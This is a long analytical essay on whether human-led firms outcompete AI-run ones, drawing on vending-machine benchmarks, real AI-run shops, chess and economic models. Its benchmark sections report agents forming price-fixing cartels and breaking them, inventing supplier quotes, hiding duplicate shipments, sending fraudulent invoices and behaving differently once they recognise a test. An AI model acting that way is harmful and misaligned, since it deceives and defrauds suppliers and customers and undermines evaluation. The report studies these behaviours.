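These September 2026 scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the main leaderboard. Each average is based on only five or six runs, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Running the business for a year cost $810 in computing fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, and the two were nearly level after subtracting those fees.

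The meltdowns have largely disappeared among the top-ranked models. Andon Labs finds that the best models work as steadily in the last month as in the first, and that they stand out by getting good prices from suppliers. Staying on task for a simulated year is no longer the obstacle for these models that it was in early 2025. This is consistent with METR's longer time horizons, and the comparison now depends on the quality of the agent's decisions.

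AI agents still have a lot of room to improve, if Andon Labs is right that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Epoch AI describes the figure as what a strong human strategy could reach, but it is a calculation, not a human player's score. Andon Labs assumed that a competent manager would first find the best products and suppliers, then earn about $206 a day for the remaining 302 days. Nobody has shown that a person could find those products and prices within two months. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the estimate. The best score has been rising by $822 a month and at that rate would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, although few trends in AI have stayed linear for that long.

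The models also rank differently in the two simulations. Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 with the vending machine, the third-best result on the leaderboard, but lost most of NovaMind's money in its best run. Fable 5 came first among the models in CEO-Bench but ended its vending year with only about $5,700. This may be because careful buying and thrift suit a vending machine, while a software company has to spend heavily before it earns anything. If so, a model's score in one kind of business does not reliably predict how it would do in another, and "strategic judgment" may be too broad a name for what either test measures.

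### Cartels, false quotes and broken agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. They often try to fix prices. Suppose two agents buy cans for $1 each and compete for 40 customers a day, each of whom buys one can. If both charge $3, they split the customers evenly and each makes $40. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and attracts 35 of the customers, it makes $52.50 and the other makes $10. If both cut, each makes $30. Both agents make more by agreeing to charge $3 than by both cutting their prices, but either can make even more by breaking the agreement while the other keeps to it.

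In one set of simulated vending games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times's *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 started every cartel in its first five Arena games but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

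Lying to suppliers could explain part of the scores in the table above, but cartels can't, because each agent was alone in those runs. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Another time, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, and it refused most refunds.

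It is unclear how much of the money came from dishonesty, since Andon Labs hasn't published scores that exclude dishonest gains. But good results evidently don't require misconduct. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest average, never lied in Andon Labs' tests, and Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in the Arena and turned it down every time.

These tactics would be worth less to a real company. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and a supplier who discovers a false quote can refuse to deal with the buyer again. Such consequences tend to arrive late, so a simulation that has no courts and ends after a year makes both the cartel and the betrayal look like better strategy than they are.

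Some agents also recognize that they are in a test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the published paper how the simulator sets demand. When a supplier went bankrupt, the agent suspected a trap. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the designers do let suppliers cheat and fail. An agent that treats every setback as a trick in the test might behave quite differently in a real shop, and we can't infer from its score whether it would do better or worse there.

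### Two simulations that people did play

The human baseline in the original Vending-Bench was one person who played for five hours and finished with a net worth of $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218. Later models also beat the human's score, including the open-source Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Aigazine. One player who had never seen the game is a very weak standard, but the result still counts slightly against a human edge. It also shows that the $63,000 estimate tells us little about how people actually perform.

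In a larger comparison in 2024, Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shaz Ansari and Amal Zahra, researchers linked to the University of Cambridge, had 344 people play a simulation of the American car industry. The players were students from universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives from a South Asian bank. Each ran a car company over several rounds, choosing designs, prices and production while a simulated board monitored the results. The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and described the outcome in *Harvard Business Review*.

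GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure, including market share and profit, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. The simulation included sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand like the one at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. GPT-4o had focused so narrowly on growth and profit that it had little room to adapt. The best students had kept inventories low, avoided rigid contracts and grown more slowly.

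This is the closest thing to direct evidence for a human advantage in strategy, since the students prepared for an event they couldn't predict. It doesn't suggest that experience helps, because the top executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed both sooner than the students. The experiment also compared one model with the best of several hundred people. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and nobody has published a repeat with a current model. Fable 5's contingency plans in CEO-Bench suggest that newer agents prepare for bad outcomes, although one of its three companies still went bankrupt.

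### Project Vend

In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop, made up of a refrigerator and some baskets, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers by text message. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for a fee. Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

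Claudius's errors had little to do with long-range planning, and anyone who compared prices with costs could have spotted most of them within a day. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and it let employees talk it into discounts even though they were nearly its only customers.

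Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop, which had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had customer records and could see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic gave much of the credit to these procedures, which are standard in retail.

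The company also added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and stop the giveaways, but this helped less. When Claudius asked whether it could be lenient with a customer, the AI chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same kind of model, so the chief executive probably shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. A company that replaces its human executives with copies of the model that does the work might have the same problem.

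By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents made all the business decisions, and people helped with orders and restocking when an agent asked and paid for it. A machine that Andon Labs later supplied to *The Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A simulated customer might complain or ask for a refund, but the reporters set out to ruin the business and told each other what they learned.

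### Luna's shop and Mona's café

Andon Labs moved on to larger premises in 2026 with Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. An AI agent called Luna runs the store and started with $100,000, according to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026). Luna negotiates with suppliers and hires people to work in the store.

In August, Luna dismissed one of its workers, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it. A human manager would be unlikely to wait for 17 late shifts before acting. The failure was one of memory and attention rather than judgment about the future, and a better record system might fix it, as it did for Claudius.

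Slashdot reported that the store was losing money fast, and that when a reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September, it had no customers and stocked little that anyone needed. One visit is weak evidence about sales, but unappealing stock is a more serious sign than a forgotten policy, because Luna chose what kind of store to run, and an attendance record or price check would not correct that choice.

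An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its first two weeks in May. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, puts sales at 44,000 kronor, or roughly $5,000, and adds that Mona accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. The sales figure is before rent, ingredients and wages. Some customers may also have come out of curiosity about an AI manager, and that curiosity would fade as such cafés became common.

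Andon Labs signed the lease in Stockholm before handing the café to the agent Mona to run, so people made the decision that was hardest to reverse. The same was true of Project Vend, where Anthropic decided to open a shop and chose its location.

No one set up a similar business run by a person to compare with Luna's or Mona's. New shops run by people also lose money, often for longer than these two have been open, so an early loss doesn't show that a person would have done better with the same premises and budget.

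### Businesses that agents chose for themselves

Two recent experiments let the agent choose the business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. The agents' false invoices totaled $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs canceled them all. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them advertisements. Most agents were idle most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The experiment cost about $2,800 in computing and $360 in purchases.

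An instruction to make as much money as possible in three days leaves little room for strategy and may well encourage fraud. Andon Labs set stricter rules for its Make Me a Million-Bench, published on December 5, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece, without human help. They couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

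| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, buying only $65 of advertising per business. It also read the delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. A business that did nothing would have beaten it. The ranking therefore reflects how much each model risked more than how well it chose.

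Fable 5.2's businesses came closest to working. Two of them, which sold energy reports for building permits and same-day funeral programs, made six of its 11 sales, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The funeral business still lost $503, the most of all 15 businesses. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about 26 sales and $1,640. The extra revenue would have covered almost all of its $1,013 total loss, before the cost of filling the extra orders.

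This gap in sales per click is the experiment's only comparison with humans, and it compares businesses that were a few days old with established ones. It also concerns how well the agent's websites persuaded visitors, which Fable 5.2 could test and improve within days. But 77 hours of trading can't show whether selling same-day funeral programs is a good business. Andon Labs would have to keep the business open for many months to find out.

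## Whether human-led firms would outcompete fully automated ones

Barak and Edelman imagined AI agents competing with a human-led firm that used the same AI, but none of the agents in the previous section faced such a competitor. Chess has the closest thing to a long record of this kind of contest, because people have teamed up with computers since the 1990s. Chess games produce results much faster than business strategies do, but the record shows how the human contribution changed as the machines improved.

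### Human–computer teams in chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player uses a computer during the game. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). Larger "freestyle" tournaments followed, in which people could use computers however they liked.

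*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by teams in the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, the teams' best years, with about as many by computers playing alone in the same period. It uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's moves, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

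People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers freely and can think about a move for days or weeks. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game in which the programs of the time preferred a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the opponent could then set up a blockade and draw, so he chose another move, which led to an endgame he could win. He could foresee this because he understood this type of position, while the programs could not calculate that far ahead.

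That was a human advantage in long-range planning, and it largely disappeared once programs began to evaluate positions with neural networks. In the 32nd world championship final, which began in 2020, Edwards spent 37 moves getting an opponent to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than the 50 moves the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move, and the game ended in a draw. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes one win to a clerical error and the other to an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Apart from such errors and forfeits, the final's other 120 games produced a single win.

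Wins have since become even rarer. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. The 34th final began in December 2024, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) found that 54% of its games had finished, all as draws.

If some human partners still contributed much more than others, their teams should win now and then. But the draws may also reflect a ceiling in chess, where nobody can win if both sides play almost perfectly, however good the human partner is. Business appears to be far from such a ceiling, since the best agent in CEO-Bench earned less than 1% of the estimated maximum. A fairer chess test would pit human-computer teams against programs alone, starting from unbalanced positions as a leading computer championship does.

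### When a human partner helps

Experiments on human–AI teams cover many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The differences below are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

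| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the human-AI team did worse than whichever partner was better alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same setup was used to detect fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The difference may arise because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to ignore it.

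If strategy follows this pattern, an executive with an AI adviser will outperform an AI chief executive only while the executive is the better strategist. Once the AI is better, the executive's decisions will make the firm perform worse. Barak and Edelman's adviser explains its recommendations in terms that people can measure, but in these experiments explanations did not significantly affect team performance.

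The comparison is unfair to teams in one respect, because it measures them against the better partner, which is identified with hindsight. A board that can't tell whether its executive or its AI is the better strategist might as well choose between them at random. For the hotel reviews, choosing at random would give 64% accuracy on average, below the team's 69%. Strategic results take so long to arrive that many boards will be in this position, and for them a mixed team is a reasonable hedge.

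The experiments also predate today's agents, and about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options. Teams did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, but the difference of +0.19 could be due to chance. Writing a strategy is partly creative work, so a team may be more useful for drafting options than for choosing among them.

Groups of people and AI models can do better than pairs. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone because the two made different mistakes, which partly canceled out. A board could apply this by collecting independent judgments from its directors and several AI models, instead of letting one executive accept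 or reject an AI's plan.

### The case for a firm without people

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that an automated firm would benefit more from being digital than from being clever. A company needs years to find and train an outstanding engineer or manager, but it could make as many copies of an AI one as it could afford to run. Patel imagines replacing Google's middle managers, about 30,000 people, with copies of one AI chief executive, which could check every product plan and would all follow the same strategy.

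The copies could also share what they learn, so a central AI might learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. The economist Ronald Coase explained companies as a way to save the costs of arranging everything through the market. By that theory, lower coordination costs inside firms should make them larger. A successful automated firm could also copy itself into a new industry, which human firms find hard because they can't reproduce their culture.

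Dwarkesh Patel also thinks strategy would justify enormous spending. In an essay, he suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, which could simulate many five-year futures before acting. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how fully automated firms will work. It assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, including the strategic ability that Barak and Edelman questioned. The simulations would help only if they predicted customers and rivals well.

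To copy good managers, a firm must also know which ones are good. If 1,024 managers each made ten yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all ten right. A firm that copied this manager into every division would be copying someone who was only lucky, and it wouldn't find out until the next results arrived. Dwarkesh Patel accepts that a firm would still need profits and losses to correct its internal plans. An automated firm has to wait as long for those results as any other firm.

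The consultancy BCG also argues that fully automated firms would have lower costs and react faster. It imagines an automated insurer that charges half as much as its rivals and settles claims in minutes, and it suggests that such firms could set strategy weekly instead of annually. But a human-led insurer can also use agents to handle claims. The automated firm would save only the executives' pay and the time they take to approve things. In a company with costs of $1 billion a year, ten executives who earn $2 million each account for 2%. Most of the advantages in both accounts are therefore reasons to automate the work below the top. Which firm wins depends on how much the executives slow decisions down and whether their judgment is better than the agents'.

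### How one weak decision can waste the rest

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, its O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. A company can likewise fail through bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent. Leaving out capital, expected output is

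*y* = *B* · *n* · *q₁* · *q₂* · … · *q_n*

where *n* is the number of tasks, *B* is the output per worker if everything goes perfectly, and each *q* is the share of the product's value that remains, on average, after one task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the everyday example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe.

Suppose a firm has ten tasks, one of which is setting strategy. AI does the other nine.

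| Quality of each of the other nine tasks | Output with strategy at 0.60 | Output with strategy at 0.65 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 23.2% of the maximum | 25.2% | 1.9 points |
| 0.99 | 54.8% | 59.4% | 4.6 points |

As AI improves at everything other than strategy, a slightly better strategist becomes worth more to a firm. This favors human-led firms as long as humans are the better strategists. If AI is better at strategy too, keeping a human in charge costs a firm more as AI improves at the rest of the work.

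Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within one chain of tasks, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. That limits what copying can do for strategy. A firm with a million copies of a mediocre strategist may get a million plans, but it still lacks the skill to pick a good one.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest, and workers' income can rise. An executive whose agents handle the reports and routine approvals could spend a whole month on one market entry, so an AI would have to outperform an executive with more time for such decisions than today's overworked executives have.

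But Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. A firm might therefore stay human-led through years of steady AI progress and then suddenly hand over most of its leadership work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also predicts jumps, but attributes them to the savings from letting AI run neighboring steps together. In its data, AI is more likely to take over a step if it already does the neighboring ones. The data cover jobs in general rather than boardrooms, but they suggest that strategy would be hard to keep as the only human step in an otherwise automated process.

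### Trust, liability and plans that owners cannot check

A new automated firm would at first lack the unwritten knowledge that people at an established firm have, such as which customers will forgive a late delivery. This gap probably wouldn't last, because agents that take part in every order and complaint can record what they learn and share it with every copy of themselves.

Trust may be a longer-lasting advantage for human-led firms. BCG notes that customers might doubt whether a new automated insurer would pay their claims, and suggests that established companies could guarantee its promises. People would then supply the credibility while AI set the strategy. This would keep some human-led firms in business but wouldn't give them an edge in judgment. BCG advises established companies, so it has an incentive to argue that they will still be needed.

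Legal responsibility can keep a person involved in work that AI does well. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores how automatable a task is by its least automatable step. If four writing steps score 1 and a fifth, with potentially fatal legal consequences, scores 0, the average is 0.8 but the task scores 0. By this rule, if somebody has to answer in court for a decision to enter a market, the whole decision needs a person even if AI does the study, the forecast and the plan, though that person doesn't have to be good at strategy.

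Full automation may be riskier for a firm's owners than for its customers. Dwarkesh Patel expects automated firms to have no conflicts of interest between managers and the company, but he concedes that the conflict between the company and its shareholders would get worse, because the AI running the firm would have access to all its information while outside shareholders would have almost none.

Suppose an AI chief executive would raise a company's value by 10% if it served the owners faithfully, but with probability *p* it pursues some other goal and they lose everything. The owners gain on average only if 1.1 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so *p* has to be below about 9%. Nobody has the records to estimate *p* for a ten-year strategy, and early results might look fine even if the AI is pursuing another goal. A second AI auditing the first might miss the problem if both are copies of one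 model, because they may share the same fault, as the two agents in Anthropic's office shop probably did.

Shareholders can't fully check human executives either, but they have long experience of how executives cheat, and courts, contracts and share-based pay designed to discourage it. It is unclear how much of this would work on an AI, so a cautious owner might reasonably prefer a human strategist who is slightly worse than the AI.

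### What human approval is worth

A simple example shows when it pays to wait for a person. An automated firm makes 100 decisions a month and gets 60% of them right. In a rival firm, a person approves every decision, which raises the share to 65% but leaves time for only 20 decisions. If a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses *L*, the monthly results are

automated: 100 × (0.60 − 0.40 · *L*)

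human-led: 20 × (0.65 − 0.35 · *L*)

| Loss from a wrong decision | Automated firm | Human-led firm | Human-led firm if approval adds no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.7 | −8 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| 2 | −20 | −1 | −4 |

The two firms are equally profitable when a wrong decision costs about 1.42. The faster firm does better when errors cost less than that, and the firm that reviews its decisions does better when they cost more. Above about 1.86, both firms lose money and should stop making such decisions.

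If the person approving decisions doesn't make them more accurate, the human-led firm earns a fifth as much as its automated rival when decisions are profitable and loses a fifth as much when they aren't. It loses less only because it makes fewer decisions, which the automated firm could also do. Human approval would then have no business value, though it might satisfy a regulator or reassure a customer.

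Adding five points of accuracy is hard because reviewers also overrule good decisions. If the AI gets 40 of every 100 decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrects 11 of those and overrules 6 of the 60 right ones raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and the reviewer corrects and overrules at the same rates, the reviewer fixes about one mistake and overrules nine or ten good decisions, so accuracy falls to 87%. At those rates, the reviewer stops helping once the AI is right about 73% of the time. Similarly, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people improved on weaker AI and made stronger AI's results worse.

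A human-led firm doesn't need a person to approve every decision, however. Suppose a mistake loses 1 on 80 of the 100 decisions and 1.7 on the other 20. Agents that make all 100 decisions alone earn 14.4. If a person reviews only the 20 high-stakes decisions, the firm earns 17.1, an improvement of 2.7. An automated firm that avoids those 20 decisions earns 16, so knowing which decisions are dangerous accounts for 1.6 of the improvement and the person's judgment accounts for the other 1.1.

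The delay also matters less as decisions get larger. If a board takes three months to approve a factory that takes five years to build, it adds 5% to the wait. The automated firm's speed therefore helps most in pricing and advertising, and least in the commitments where Barak and Edelman expected AI to have little advantage.

### What competition would reward

A firm with better strategic judgment won't necessarily outcompete one with worse judgment. Suppose two firms each make ten major commitments over 30 years, and the human-led firm is right 65% of the time and the automated one 60%. The human-led firm would have more successes only about half the time. The automated firm would have more about a third of the time, and the rest would be ties. Differences in cost and speed, however, affect their profits every month. Competition could therefore favor automated firms because they are cheaper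 to run, even if they choose markets slightly less well.

Making decisions faster also gives a firm more chances to fail. If each decision has a one-in-1,000 chance of bankrupting the firm, an automated firm that makes 100 decisions a month has a 30% chance of surviving the year, while a human-led firm that makes 20 has a 79% chance. An owner might well choose the human-led firm, but automated firms could still take more than half of the market. If 100 firms of each kind start at the same size, about 30 automated firms and 79 human-led ones survive the year. If the surviving automated firms triple in size while the surviving human-led ones grow by 10%, automated firms end the year with slightly more than half the market.

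These numbers are invented, and regulators or lenders might step in long before 70 firms failed. But the example shows that automated firms could come to dominate an industry without being better run on average, even if human-led firms were the wiser choice for their owners.

### Work once AI can do every task

The weaker claim for a human edge is that people will remain worth employing for strategy even if AI is as good or better at it. In economists' models where AI can do every task, whether this holds depends on what stays scarce.

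Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all bottleneck work, probably including decision making. He reasons that if AI did only some of this work and people did the rest, the amount AI did would keep growing with the supply of computing power, while the amount people did would stay the same. Economic growth would then depend on getting more of the work people did, so the economy would eventually use computing power for that work too.

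Workers' share of total income in this model can't exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the world's computing power and *H* is the amount that would be needed to reproduce all human work. *H* stays fixed while *Q* grows, so the share tends to zero. It may take a long time to get there. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the computers in the economy. By those figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, compared with 8 billion people. This is a crude comparison, since an AI may need far less computing than a brain for some work and far more for other work.

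Whether scarcity protects people depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that automation is gradual and that, among the tasks that use a given skill, those needing the least computing are automated first. If the limit is knowledge of how to automate the work, computing power is already plentiful when the method is discovered, and wages can drop suddenly. A strategist whose job would take an enormous simulation to replace would be relatively safe only in the first case.

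Scarce computing power also goes to the uses that earn the most, and few are worth more than setting a large company's strategy. If AI made even slightly better decisions than people, firms would probably use it for their biggest decisions before they automated bookkeeping, so scarcity would protect accountants' jobs more than chief executives' jobs. If AI were only as good as chief executives, firms would have little reason to use scarce computing power to replace them, and the executives would keep their jobs.

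In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank small, basic tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines or people can do the tasks below some threshold, and only people can do those above it. As the threshold rises, the effect on wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines can eventually do every task, and wages collapse. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages may rise forever.

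Korinek and Suh argue that the complexity of tasks humans can perform has a maximum because the brain's computing capacity is finite. They simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that in the 20-year scenario, wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete.

If Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of prediction, an AI only has to match executives' modest results to take over their job, and this may require less computing than the prestige of strategy suggests. Their claim that AI will gain little advantage in strategy is therefore compatible with AI doing all of it, because in these models an AI that is equally good and cheaper is enough to end the human role.

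A shortage of data could limit automation for longer than a shortage of computing power. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improve the tasks that machines already do and extend the range of tasks they can take on. In the model, the last stages of automation are always slow, even if everything is eventually automated, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If that share fell in proportion to 1/*t*, going from 10% to 1% would take nine times as long as reaching 10% did. Strategy produces so few outcomes to learn from that it could well be among the last tasks to be automated, although long-run wages stagnate in this model too.

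### Laws that require human directors

People could also keep strategic roles because society reserves them for humans. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples and find that enough such "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Company law already reserves some board seats for people. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and the United Kingdom requires at least one director to be. According to BCG, no jurisdiction recognizes AI as a legal person, so an AI cannot formally lead a company or sign binding documents. BCG expects human founders to carry those responsibilities for the foreseeable future.

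A director can satisfy a law requiring human leadership by signing whatever the agents propose. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes a period in which many companies have a human board and some human workers but effectively no people in management. If the board of such a company rarely reviewed what it approved, agents would run the company in practice, even though it would legally count as human-led.

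Companies may also avoid the rules altogether. Davis (2026) writes in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that American companies can incorporate in any state, and that Delaware gets about a quarter of its annual budget from the resulting fees. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Davis quotes, argues that an algorithm could control an anonymous company and so use the company's rights to own property and sign contracts. LoPucki thinks competition between states makes this almost impossible to regulate. Davis is more hopeful, and proposes that company law require openness about owners and directors so that non-human ones can be excluded.

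If human directors improve a company's decisions, its owners have a reason to appoint them even if the law doesn't require it. The legal requirement matters mainly when owners would rather not have human directors, so if boards stay human, that would be poor evidence that people are better at strategy.

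## What findings would refute the claim or its opposite

Better evidence would come from tests that could refute either the claim or its opposite. The strong version of the claim predicts that people will choose better strategies than AI agents in a fair comparison, and the weak version predicts that firms will keep paying people to choose strategies. The opposite view is that AI agents will surpass people at strategy soon after surpassing them at verifiable tasks.

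| Finding | Counts against | Earliest useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents beat experienced managers in a simulated company with rules that neither has seen | Strong version | Within months |
| Agents' forecasts and plans beat specialists' over five years | Strong version | 2031 |
| Results get worse when executives overrule an agent's strategic choices | Strong version | One to ten years, depending on the decision |
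| Firms without human strategists gain market share where the law permits them | Weak version | Probably the 2030s |
| Pay for strategic roles falls relative to pay for other work | Weak version | Several years |
| Agents stop improving at slowly judged work but keep improving at verifiable tasks | Opposite view | About two years |
| Good human players keep their lead through several generations of models | Opposite view | About two years |

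### One simulated company for people and agents

A simulation is the quickest test because it can cover ten years in hours. Chen and colleagues reported no human scores for CEO-Bench, but Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave people and agents the same job in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* Each player ran the finances of a consumer lender for 132 simulated months, starting with $15 million. Once a month, the player could close the books to see accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive, and a player who ran out of cash scored zero.

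Two finance professionals survived all 11 years and averaged $152.2 million. The best of the 11 AI models, the small Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $78.8 million, and five models never reached the end. The professionals had built up cash in the first 20 months, before a downturn that eliminated most of the agents between months 40 and 60. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of its months, which looks more like neglect than bad strategy.

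This supports the strong version only weakly, because it involved just two people and models from early 2026 or before. Han and colleagues also had two experts check the simulator's accounts, and those experts had the same amounts of experience as the two players (more than 8 and more than 14 years). If they were the same people, they may have known the simulator better than the agents did.

A more convincing test would use rules written after the models' training ended and dozens of managers who had never seen those rules. The managers should have AI agents to do their analysis, since Barak and Edelman's claim is about people with AI tools. The test should also cover several kinds of business. If agents working alone still scored higher than the managers, the strong version of the claim would have failed in conditions where it ought to hold.

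If the managers kept beating successive models, that would count against the opposite view, but it is easy to conclude this too early. The professional forecasters' lead over AI bots grew from 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 to about 20 by mid-2025, according to Wilson, before almost disappearing within a year. Deciding in advance how much agents must improve at quickly checked work before a lasting gap counts as evidence would be safer. One standard might be a METR time horizon of a working year, which agents would reach in mid-2028 at the current pace. If agents reached that standard without gaining on the managers, their skill at quickly checked work would evidently not be carrying over to strategic judgment.

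### Forecasts that nobody can score until 2031

Researchers could also ask agents and specialists for forecasts one, two, five and ten years ahead, and publish them before anyone knows the outcomes. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that any AI lead should shrink at the longest ranges. If it grew instead, that would be strong evidence against their argument. Plans are harder to score than forecasts, because a company can carry out only one.

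The forecasts would come from 2026 models, which will be obsolete by 2031. If those models beat the specialists over five years, the strong version of the claim would be very hard to defend. If they lost, defenders of the opposite view could fairly reply that newer models would do better, but showing that would take another five years.

### Why market evidence will be slow

Profits seem the natural test of strategy, but luck affects them so much that a real advantage can stay hidden for decades. The number of firm-years needed in each of two equal groups is

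*n* = 2 · (*z₁* + *z₂*)² · *σ*² / *δ*²

where *δ* is the difference in annual return to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of firms' returns. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z₁* is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *z₂* is 0.84. If returns vary by 30 percentage points and human-led firms earn 2 points more or less than automated ones,

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 2² = 2 × 7.84 × 225 ≈ 3,500

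| True difference in annual return | Firm-years in each group | Firms in each group, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,100 | 2,820 |
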